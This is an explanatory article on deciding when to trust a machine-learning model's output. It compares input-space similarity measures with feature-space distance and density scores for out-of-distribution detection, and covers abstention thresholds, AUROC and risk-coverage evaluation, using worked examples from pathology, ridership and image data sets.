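# Input similarity and feature-space position as signals of when to trust a model's output

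## Two ways to ask whether an input is familiar

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed set of examples, its training data, and then returns an output for almost any input, even one unlike those examples. In an example from the textbook chapter *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a model fitted to daily passenger counts at a Chicago train station up to August 2016 predicts 20.1 for 1 June 2020, during the pandemic. The true figure, on the same scale, was 0.002. The model's margin of error for that day is about as wide as for an ordinary day in 2016.

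People who deploy models want a reliability score with each output to help them decide whether to act on it. Some scores measure how closely the raw input resembles the raw training data. Others measure where the input falls among the training examples in the model's internal representation. The two kinds of score often disagree.

A tissue slide can be unfamiliar by one measure and familiar by the other. Pathologists cut tissue into thin slices and stain them, most often with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple-blue, and eosin, which turns the surrounding material pink. Laboratories buy different dyes and apply them differently. For *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries, and the slides came back in drastically different colours. Suppose one hospital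 trains a network to find tumours on its own slides, and a second hospital with a much pinker stain sends it a new one. The new slide's pixel values will be unlike those of any training slide. But its cells may have the same shapes as thousands of cells in the training slides, and if the network's internal description records shape and hardly any colour, its description of the new slide will be close to its descriptions of the training slides.

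Whether a difference between input images also appears in a network's feature space depends on the network. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues measured this in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019). Most of the large tissue-image models examined in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) group slides more clearly by hospital than by biology.

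### The two spaces

A network can be split into two parts. The feature extractor, h, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), called the features. The read-out, g, usually a single layer, turns the features into an output, so the whole network computes g(h(x)). The classifier in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is a typical small example. It takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, and h turns these into 512 features. The read-out then turns the features into ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

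A deep network computes many intermediate representations of its input, so where to split it into a feature extractor and a classifier is a modelling choice, as the course notes *Representation Learning* explain. The usual place is just before the last layer. In pathology, most researchers now use a large pre-trained extractor unchanged and train only a small classifier on top, according to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026).

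*Input space* is the space of raw inputs, such as pixels or words, or of hand-made descriptions of them that training does not change, such as a list of chemical properties. *Feature space* is the space that contains h(x). A distance in feature space is specific to one trained model and changes when the model is retrained, whereas a distance in input space is the same for every model.

The read-out receives only h(x), so two inputs with identical features get identical outputs, however different they look. This is a reason to measure distance in feature space, which ignores differences that cannot affect the output, such as a change of colour that h discards. But if h has discarded something that mattered, no distance computed from h(x) can detect the difference. The same choice arises in the Chicago example, where the model runs on derived features but the chapter's familiarity check runs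 on the raw passenger counts. The chapter recommends measuring distance both ways and seeing which gives more relevant results.

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Strictly, the term depends only on where the input came from. A slide from the second hospital is OOD even when its stain matches the first hospital's exactly, though no distance in either space could then show that it is OOD.

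OOD inputs also differ in whether the network can still answer correctly. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so the network may well still be right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and the pinker stain is another such shift. But when the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, the correct answer is not among the network's options, so any class it picks is wrong.

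### What trusting an output means

Here, trusting an output means acting on it instead of abstaining. For the tissue network, abstaining might mean passing the slide to a pathologist.

When is acting worthwhile? Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong answer cost c, and let abstaining be worth 0. If the output has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected payoff of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c.

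This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

p > c/(1 + c).

If the penalty for a mistake is four times the reward for a right answer, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. An output with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If there is no penalty for mistakes, the threshold is zero and one should always answer.

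Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces the idea to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on letting a classifier reject an input. Jiang chooses the threshold t first, then sets the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same rule to chatbots, where an error penalty of 3 makes it worth answering only above 75% confidence. They note that giving 0.75 of a mark for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors creates the same incentive.

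Abstaining usually carries a penalty too, because it takes up the pathologist's time. If that penalty is a, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), or 0.7 when c is 4 and a is 0.5. A missed tumour and a false alarm also do different amounts of harm, so a real hospital would need more than one c. The rule keeps the same form in both cases.

The rule depends only on p, the chance that the output is correct, and on the penalties the user sets. It does not use distance, and it does not supply p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, for language models, such a scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. A reliability score stands in for p, so it is useful only to the extent that it tracks correctness.

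Suppose a distance separates the two hospitals' slides perfectly, and the network is right on 95% of the near ones and 95% of the far ones. The distance then identifies the hospital but doesn't help decide when to answer. If accuracy on the far slides is 85% instead, the distance carries information about errors, but with c at 4 both groups are still above the threshold of 0.8, so the hospital should act on every output. The distance changes a decision only if accuracy on the far slides drops below 80%.

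A model should sometimes reject familiar inputs too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which the answer is a close call. For example, a slide with the usual stain and a borderline growth may lie close to many training examples, but if only half of them are tumours, p is about 0.5.

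### Near and far in each space

An input can be near the training data or far from it in each of the two spaces, which makes four combinations. Suppose a network names the animal in a photograph, and its training set includes many pictures of one grey cat on one sofa, all taken from the same tripod.

- **Near in both spaces:** someone takes another picture of the sleeping cat from the tripod a second later.
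- **Far in both spaces:** someone feeds the network a scanned tax form.
- **Far in input space, near in feature space:** someone moves the tripod a hand's breadth to the left, so that almost every pixel changes while the features still land among the cats.
- **Near in input space, far in feature space:** someone leaves the tripod alone but knocks the lens out of focus, so that the pixel values change little while the fur and whiskers disappear and the features drift away from every training example.

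*Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) observes that small shifts, rotations and crops can produce large pixel distances between pictures that look alike to a person. Pictures that look quite different can also be close in pixel distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) gives the standard example of blurring, which causes a large visible change but a small pixel distance. In these two mixed cases, the distance between the pictures in feature space depends on which differences the network learned to ignore and which it learned to exaggerate.

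The choice between pixel distance and feature distance matters only when an input is familiar by one measure and unfamiliar by the other. A cut-off on pixel distance leads the user to discard the answer for the moved tripod and act on the answer for the blurred picture, while a cut-off on feature distance leads to the opposite choices.

My cat pictures would favor the feature-space rule, but other cases favor pixel distance. A cat-shaped cushion in an unfamiliar room is far from the training photographs in pixels, yet its features may land among the cats, and "cat" is wrong. A speck of dust on the lens might push the features well away from the training examples while the answer stays right. One case where the two distances disagree isn't enough to decide which to trust, so we have to count errors.

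### Measuring how good a score is

Here are five slides, in order of their distance from the training data. It does not matter which space the distance is measured in. The last column gives the error rate if the hospital acts on the outputs for that slide and all nearer slides.

| Slide | Distance | Output | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | right | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| B | 1.4 | right | 0 of 2 (0%) |
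| C | 2.1 | wrong | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| D | 2.6 | right | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| E | 3.9 | wrong | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Here the errors are the positives, since a larger distance is supposed to signal an error. The two errors (C and E) and three right answers (A, B and D) make six pairs. E is farther out than all three right answers, while C is farther out than A and B but nearer than D. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

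An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were labelled positive. Suppose D and E came from the second hospital and the other three from the first. If "second hospital" is the positive label, all six pairs are in the correct order, and the same five distances now have an AUROC of 1. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call the two targets the failure label and the outlier label. They complain that researchers often say they want to detect failures but then test against outliers.

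The last column of the table is a *risk-coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of inputs one acts on, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the trade-off between them in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Both measures matter, because a diagnostic tool with no errors is of little use if it reports on only 2% of its samples. Risk does not always rise with coverage. Here it rises to 33% at C and falls to 25% at D, because ranking by distance placed a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

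Averaging the five error rates gives the area under the curve, about 0.20. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and score 0.13. A random ranking would score 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that the area therefore depends on how many mistakes the network makes as well as on how well the score ranks them. That makes it a poor way to compare how well scores from different networks rank mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues still prefer it to the AUROC because some methods alter the network to get a score, and a method that adds easily spotted mistakes can raise its AUROC while making the whole system worse.

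The hospital can't tell from either summary where to stop answering, because that depends on c. When c is 4, acting on A and B gives a total of 2. Adding C lowers the total to −2, and it never gets back above zero, so the hospital should stop after B, at 40% coverage. When c is 0.5, the best total is 2.5, from acting on the first four slides, because the gain from D outweighs the mistake on C.

The hospital should not skip this sum and stop where the error rate among the answered slides reaches 20%. The threshold of 0.8 for c = 4 applies to each output, and a batch that is 90% right overall can include a group of distant slides on which the network is right only 60% of the time. The hospital would do better to abstain on those.

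## Measuring similarity to the training data in the input space

Chemists call the region of inputs where a model is fit for use its *applicability domain*. Their models predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers that describe its structure. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues, 2020) links the interest in applicability domains to REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, which emphasizes the reliability of such predictions.

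### Boxes, hulls and neighbours

The simplest check is a bounding box, which flags any compound with a descriptor value outside the range found in the training data. Jablonka and colleagues warn that the box can contain holes where there is no training data. Suppose the heavy molecules in a training set are all large and the light ones all small. A heavy, small molecule is inside the box because its weight and size are each within range, yet no training molecule resembles it.

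A convex hull fits more tightly, like a rubber sheet stretched around the training points. A new point x is inside if it equals a weighted average of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A linear program can check this. The heavy, small molecule is now outside. But the hull also includes empty regions between training points, so if the points form a ring, the empty middle still counts as familiar.

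Both tests flag too many ordinary examples when there are many descriptors. Suppose 10,000 training examples and one new example come from the same distribution. On any one descriptor, the new value has a 2 in 10,001 chance of being the smallest or the largest. With 10,000 independent descriptors, the chance that the new example falls within the training range on all of them is (1 − 2/10,001)^10,000, or about 14%. The box therefore flags about 86% of ordinary examples, and the hull, which lies inside the box, flags even more.

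Distances to individual training examples avoid the problem of the hollow ring. The mean distance from x to its k nearest neighbours is

d_k(x) = (1/k) × (‖x − x₁‖ + ‖x − x₂‖ + … + ‖x − x_k‖),

where x₁ is the closest training example, x₂ the next closest, and so on, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. With k = 1, a single stray training example can make an input look familiar, and a larger k guards against that. For the cut-off, Jablonka and colleagues suggest a value based on the average distance between the training points themselves.

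Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, measure the radius of the neighbourhood that holds an input's k nearest training examples, and separately measure how much those neighbours' labels disagree. A large radius is a reason to reject the prediction for novelty, and mixed labels are a reason to reject it for ambiguity. In their example, a judge has a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. Either a large radius or mixed labels would give the judge reason to doubt the prediction, but collecting more data from similar people is the obvious remedy only when the radius is large.

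All these distances depend on the choice of units, and they count the same information twice when descriptors overlap. The Chicago ridership model in *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* has overlapping descriptors, since its inputs include passenger counts from 20 stations that rise and fall together. The chapter uses principal component analysis to replace the counts with uncorrelated combinations of them. Nine combinations carry 99% of the variation, and a day's score is its distance from the centre of the training data in these nine numbers. Half of the training days score below 3.7. The first six test days of August 2016 score between 4.1 and 5.2, which is within the usual range. The first six days of June 2020 all score above 9.2, farther out than at least 99.7% of the training days. The model's typical error was 0.865 in the 2016 test and 17.2 in June 2020, so here the larger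 distances correctly signalled less reliable predictions.

Distance from a centre also misses gaps inside the training data, as the hull does. Weekdays and weekends form separate clusters in the ridership data, and a strange day that fell between them would be close to the centre and so count as very similar to the training data.

### Sampling density on twelve small data sets

*Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science* (Askanazi and Grinberg, 2023) tests a distance score on twelve small data sets. Seven came from materials science, on topics such as the formation energy of transparent conducting oxides and the stability of perovskites. The other five included daily bicycle counts, household energy use and the area burnt by forest fires.

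Their score measures how densely the training data sample the surroundings of an input. A training example at distance d adds 1/d to the density, and the score D is the inverse of the total:

D = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/d_N).

An input with four training examples at distance 2 has D = 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5. An input with one example at distance 1 and three at distance 10 has D = 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77. The second input has the closer nearest neighbour, but its higher D means it counts as less well sampled, as intended.

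The model was a support vector regression, a standard method for predicting a number from a small table. Askanazi and Grinberg trained it on nine-tenths of each data set, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had predicted every point. They then sorted the test points by D into ten groups of equal size and compared the average error in each. The error grew with D in eleven of the twelve data sets, smoothly in about half of them and with strong fluctuations in the rest. They also plotted the individual predictions for four data sets. In these plots, predictions for the two nearest groups were mostly accurate and all the outliers were in the two farthest groups, even though D was only two to three times as large there as in the nearest groups.

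The separation is useful, but they show it only in plots and give no AUROC, so it is hard to compare with other scores. The test points also came from the same data sets as the training points, so the result applies to sparsely sampled regions of the training distribution and doesn't show how D would behave on inputs from a different one.

Before computing D, Askanazi and Grinberg applied Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from each descriptor whatever the earlier ones already account for. They then weighted the descriptors by their importance in the fitted model. On four data sets, there was little or no link between D and error until they took both steps. Weighting alone made little difference, and it makes D partly dependent on the model.

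The forest-fire data were the exception. Error showed no trend with D, which Askanazi and Grinberg attribute to poor descriptors. If the burnt area depends mainly on things that nobody recorded, two fires can match on every recorded number and still burn very different areas. Distance probably worked on the other tables because they had few columns, chosen for their relevance to the answer, so it measured differences that mattered. Jablonka and colleagues likewise warn that a distance is meaningful only if one chooses the descriptors and the metric with care.

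### Distances between raw images

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, treated as a row in a table, has 3,072 columns, and nobody chose them for their relevance. This causes two problems.

The first is that distances become nearly equal. Take two random points in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. Their difference in each coordinate has a variance of 2, so their squared distance averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). After taking the square root, the distance centres near √(2d), with a spread of about

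√(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1.

The spread of distances stays near 1 however large the number of dimensions d is. In 10 dimensions, a typical distance is 4.5 plus or minus 1, so some points are much closer than others. In 10,000 dimensions, it is 141 plus or minus 1. Among 10,000 training points, the nearest to a new point would be about 138 away and the farthest about 145.

Now suppose a new point is abnormal in ten coordinates, each shifted by 3. This adds 90 to the squared distance. If those ten coordinates are the whole table, the typical distance jumps from 4.5 to 10.5. If they are ten out of 10,000, it goes from 141.4 to 141.7, which is lost in the ordinary spread. (A small shift in all 10,000 coordinates would be easy to see, so high dimension does not hide every kind of change.)

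This example is a worst case because pixels are far from independent. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) quotes estimates that CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has only about 11 to 26 effective dimensions. Distances between real photographs therefore differ more from one another than the calculation suggests.

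The other problem is that much of that difference has nothing to do with the label, as with the moved tripod. Dimming a 32-by-32 color photograph by 10 levels out of 255 moves it a pixel distance of 10 × √3,072, or about 554. Changing a 5-by-5 patch of pixels by 60 levels, enough to blot out an eye or a wheel, moves it slightly less: 60 × √75, or about 520.

### Density models

A density model learns which combinations of pixel values occur in the training data, instead of treating them all alike. For any input x it returns a density p(x), the amount of probability per unit of volume around x, which researchers also call the likelihood. The idea of refusing to predict where the density is low goes back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994, according to Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

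One such model is the *normalizing flow*, an invertible function f that turns images into points following a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard normal. Its density is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the size of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume there. Autoregressive models reach a density by another route: they predict the pixels one at a time from the earlier ones and multiply the probabilities. Researchers usually report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. The unit is bits per dimension, and a lower figure means a higher density.

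Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over an image's 3,072 values the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had roughly 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single flat colour had even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder also gave the house numbers higher density, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 the higher density.

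Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow on the same pair, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Anyone who used such a density to screen inputs to an animal classifier would reject the animal images and trust the classifier's output on house numbers.

### Why unfamiliar images get high density

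Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with pixel values that have about the same mean but a smaller variance, and so fall where the density is high. They derived this explanation from an approximation for a simplified Glow, and it correctly predicted that greying an image would raise its density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a case it can't explain. When they added faint noise to the SVHN images, the density of those images fell from above CIFAR-10's to below it, although their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

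An image's simplicity is a better predictor of its likelihood. Serrà and colleagues compressed images from many data sets and found a correlation below −0.9 between compressed size and the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. They corrected for simplicity by subtracting the compressed size from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are like CIFAR-10's but show other kinds of object. There the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with an autoregressive model. After the correction, the density seems to contain only modest information about what an image shows.

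In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the layers of flows to explain this failure. The layers predict some pixels from others, and the better the prediction, the higher the density. A flow trained only on pictures of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily, because it had learned that a pixel usually resembles its neighbours, which is true of almost any picture and especially of plain ones.

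A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, despite assigning them high density, because probability is density times volume and a dense region can be tiny. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, recall the standard example of a normal distribution in d dimensions, which is densest at its centre but has nearly all its samples at a distance of about √d from there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether an input's density is typical of the training data instead of whether it is high. Kirichenko and colleagues object that such a test can't catch unfamiliar data whose densities match those of the training data.

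Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, add that simple images vary in fewer directions, so they occupy a thinner region. They illustrate this with two clusters in three dimensions. The familiar cluster has width σ in two directions, the unfamiliar one has width σ in only one, and both have a tiny width ε in the remaining directions. If σ is 1, ε is 0.0001, and only one sample in a thousand comes from the unfamiliar cluster, that cluster's peak density is still ten times that of the familiar one. Kamkari and colleagues therefore count an input as familiar only if both its density and its estimated number of local directions are high.

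Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the models or in the test. Kamkari and colleagues assume that photographs and house numbers do not overlap. The true density on house numbers would then be about zero, and the fitted model would be wrong there, in a region too small to matter in training. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failures are not clear evidence of a bad model, because a different test on the same kind of model works well. Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect density can mislead. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides spread evenly between 1 and 2 cm. All the cubes have the same density when described by side length, but the smallest have four times the density of the largest when described by volume. The cubes are the same either way, so density can't determine which of them are unusual until someone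 chooses how to describe them, as with distances.

The preference for simple images appears in many kinds of model. Lu and colleagues found it in autoregressive models, flows, diffusion models and even networks not designed to estimate density, though one of these, DINOv2, showed it only on larger images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports it for a newer family of image generators. Lu and colleagues also trained models on a single complicated photograph. Glow still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images in nearly the same order as after full training, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89. So did iGPT, an autoregressive model, but PixelCNN++, another autoregressive model, did not, with a correlation of 0.13. The rankings that persisted can hardly come from the frequency of simple images in the training data, and Lu and colleagues leave the cause open.

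Density does much better on ordinary tables. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tables, treating anomalies as the positives, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.858, scoring below 0.5 on only one table. The best-known method based on local neighbour density averaged 0.817. Kim and colleagues tuned every method on the same tables, so all these figures are somewhat inflated. They attribute the flow's performance to the tables' small number of columns and the weak correlations between them. The number of columns can't be the whole explanation, because when they reduced images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.084 to 0.349.

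Some of the fixes for images use a trained network's representation of them. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each image before measuring its density, using a pre-trained network to measure how closely the image resembles stored training examples. Images with less resemblance are perturbed more. Kirichenko and colleagues got better detection by training flows on high-level features instead of pixels. When Kim and colleagues gave their flow 512 such features per image, it reached an AUROC of 0.953 on a task built from CIFAR-10, but only 0.584 on one built from SVHN.

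## Measuring position in the learned feature space

Training makes a network's features more relevant to the label than raw pixels are, so many researchers measure distance between feature vectors instead.

Methods that measure position in feature space first run every training example through the trained network once and save its features. They then compare the features of a new input with the saved ones to get a score. The network already computes the new input's features to produce its output, so the comparison is the only extra work for each new input.

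*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets the cut-off so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no unfamiliar examples, but about 5% of familiar inputs will fail even if the network handles them well.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

Sun, Ming and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1, so that z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖. Their score is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example:

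r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖.

The mean distance to the k nearest examples worked about as well in their tests. Neither version assumes the training data have a particular shape, but both weight every direction in feature space equally.

Sun, Ming and colleagues tested the score with and without the scaling on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the scaling, a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 38% of unfamiliar ones. Without it, a cut-off set the same way accepted almost all the unfamiliar images. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, (10, 0) and (9, 3) are 3.2 apart with an angle of only 18° between them, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and 1.4 apart.

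*Cosine similarity* depends only on the angle:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two feature vectors u and v is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so searching for nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance finds the same examples as searching by cosine similarity, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++*.

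A cheaper version compares the input only with the average direction p_c of each class c and keeps the best match:

s(x) = max over c of z(x) · p_c.

*Prototype Fusion* (2026) averages this score over several layers of the network. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the angle to the nearest class mean because its features have too many dimensions for a reliable density estimate. The score relies on each class's features clustering around a single direction. If a class called "clock" contains both wristwatches and church towers, its average direction may fall between the two groups, where no clock images lie.

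*TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) searches for a small change to the input that raises the probability of the predicted class towards 1, then takes the cosine between the features before and after the change. This method stores no training features, but it needs a separate optimisation for every input.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why moving every feature vector towards the classes before scoring can make detection worse, even though familiar inputs tend to lie near their class. Suppose the move raises a familiar image's similarity to a class from 0.80 to 0.85 and an unfamiliar image's from 0.75 to 0.90. The unfamiliar image now scores higher than the familiar one. In their experiments, a rule for moving the vectors that raised the AUROC on validation data lowered it on the target benchmarks.

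### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the training features have mean (0, 0), variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between the two. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. But the first is one standard deviation out, which is common, and the second is four standard deviations out, which is very rare.

The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by dividing each squared offset by the variance in that direction. The squared distances here are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. In general, for features with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

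M(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …,

where l₁ is the offset from the mean along the first principal direction of the data, λ₁ is the variance along it, and so on. M is the squared distance, though many papers simply call it the distance.

For a classifier, the usual method computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then uses the smallest M over the classes as the score. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 images per class, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for each class when there are 2,048 features.

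The method assumes that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein show that real features can be far from meeting this assumption. They compared two image networks, SwinV2-B and a vision transformer, which classified 87.1% and 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly. With the Mahalanobis score, 58.2% of unfamiliar images went undetected for SwinV2-B, but only 31.3% for the less accurate transformer. The lengths of SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied much more than a Gaussian model would allow, and inputs with short vectors scored as familiar whether they were or not. Single-colour images often have short vectors and so pass the test, much as they did with the density models. Scaling all feature vectors to length 1 before fitting the means and the matrix improved detection fairly consistently across 44 ImageNet models.

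In materials science, for example, *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) adds a Mahalanobis score to a model of the forces between atoms. It groups the training features of each chemical element into clusters, fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each cluster in three passes over the training data, and rescales the distance so that 1 marks the upper tail of the training distances. This cut-off shows where the training data become sparse. The paper measures the link between distance and error separately because the cut-off isn't based on the size of the errors.

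### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Many directions in feature space do little to separate the classes, but each still adds a term to M. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, therefore subtract M₀, the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

R(x) = min over c of M_c(x) − M₀(x).

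Suppose two equally large classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the overall variances are 10 and 1.

| Point | Nearest class, M_c | All data, M₀ | Relative, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks (3, 4) as more unusual than (0, 0). But (3, 4) is unusual only in the second direction, along which the two classes don't differ, while (0, 0) lies halfway between the classes. The relative distance ranks (0, 0) as more unusual.

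Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked ordinary in the rest, which still contributed much of the total distance. Subtracting M₀ raised the AUROC for detecting these images from 0.75 to 0.81.

However, the subtraction can also cancel a real warning. In the example above, the points (3, 100) and (3, 4) have the same relative score of −0.9, although the first is a hundred standard deviations from its class. Subtracting also helps less once training has removed the irrelevant directions. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 and the relative version 0.931.

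### Kernel density

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training example and averages their heights at the new input:

p(x) = (1/N) × [κ(h(x), h(x₁)) + … + κ(h(x), h(x_N))].

A common choice for the bump is κ(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2b²), where the bandwidth b sets the bump's width. With b = 1, a training example at distance 1 counts about 55 times as much as one at distance 3, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the closest examples. With b = 3, it counts only 1.6 times as much. The method assumes no overall shape for the data but does assume that one bandwidth suits the whole space.

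Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, choose the bandwidth that gives the best classification accuracy in cross-validation. Summing over the whole training set is slow, so they include only the nearest neighbours, since the other terms are close to zero. They also use the neighbours' labels. For two classes, if η is the kernel-weighted share of neighbours in the first class, their estimate of the risk of error is

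min(η, 1 − η) + constant × √( η(1 − η) / (N p(x)) ).

The first term is large when the neighbours' labels differ, and the second is large when the labels differ and the neighbours are also sparse. If all the neighbours have the same label, both terms are zero, however far the neighbours are from the input. The formula therefore fails to flag a remote input whose neighbours all share a label that is wrong for that input.

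Density estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) avoids the problem by estimating the density of each feature separately and combining the results with a small classifier.

*FLatS* (2023) shows that the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are density estimates too. The first fits a Gaussian to each class, and the second estimates density from the size of the ball around the input that contains k training examples, with a smaller ball meaning a higher density. Le Lan and Dinh's objection therefore also applies here, because density depends on how the data are represented, and training determines the representation in feature space.

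### What the scores cost and how they compare

For 1.2 million training images, 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the scores need very different amounts of storage:

| Score | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours or kernel density, all examples | 2.5 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | 25 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 10 million |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 million |
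| Cosine similarity to class means | 2 million |

Even the largest of these is manageable. Ramalho and Miranda held 1.2 million vectors of 1,536 numbers each in 5 GB of memory (*Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, 2019). Sun, Ming and colleagues found that using a random 1% of the training data detected unfamiliar images nearly as well as using all of it. With the full training set and a fast neighbour-search library, their score took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including running the network, compared with 35.8 for the Mahalanobis score. They also note that inverting the covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis score requires, can be numerically unstable.

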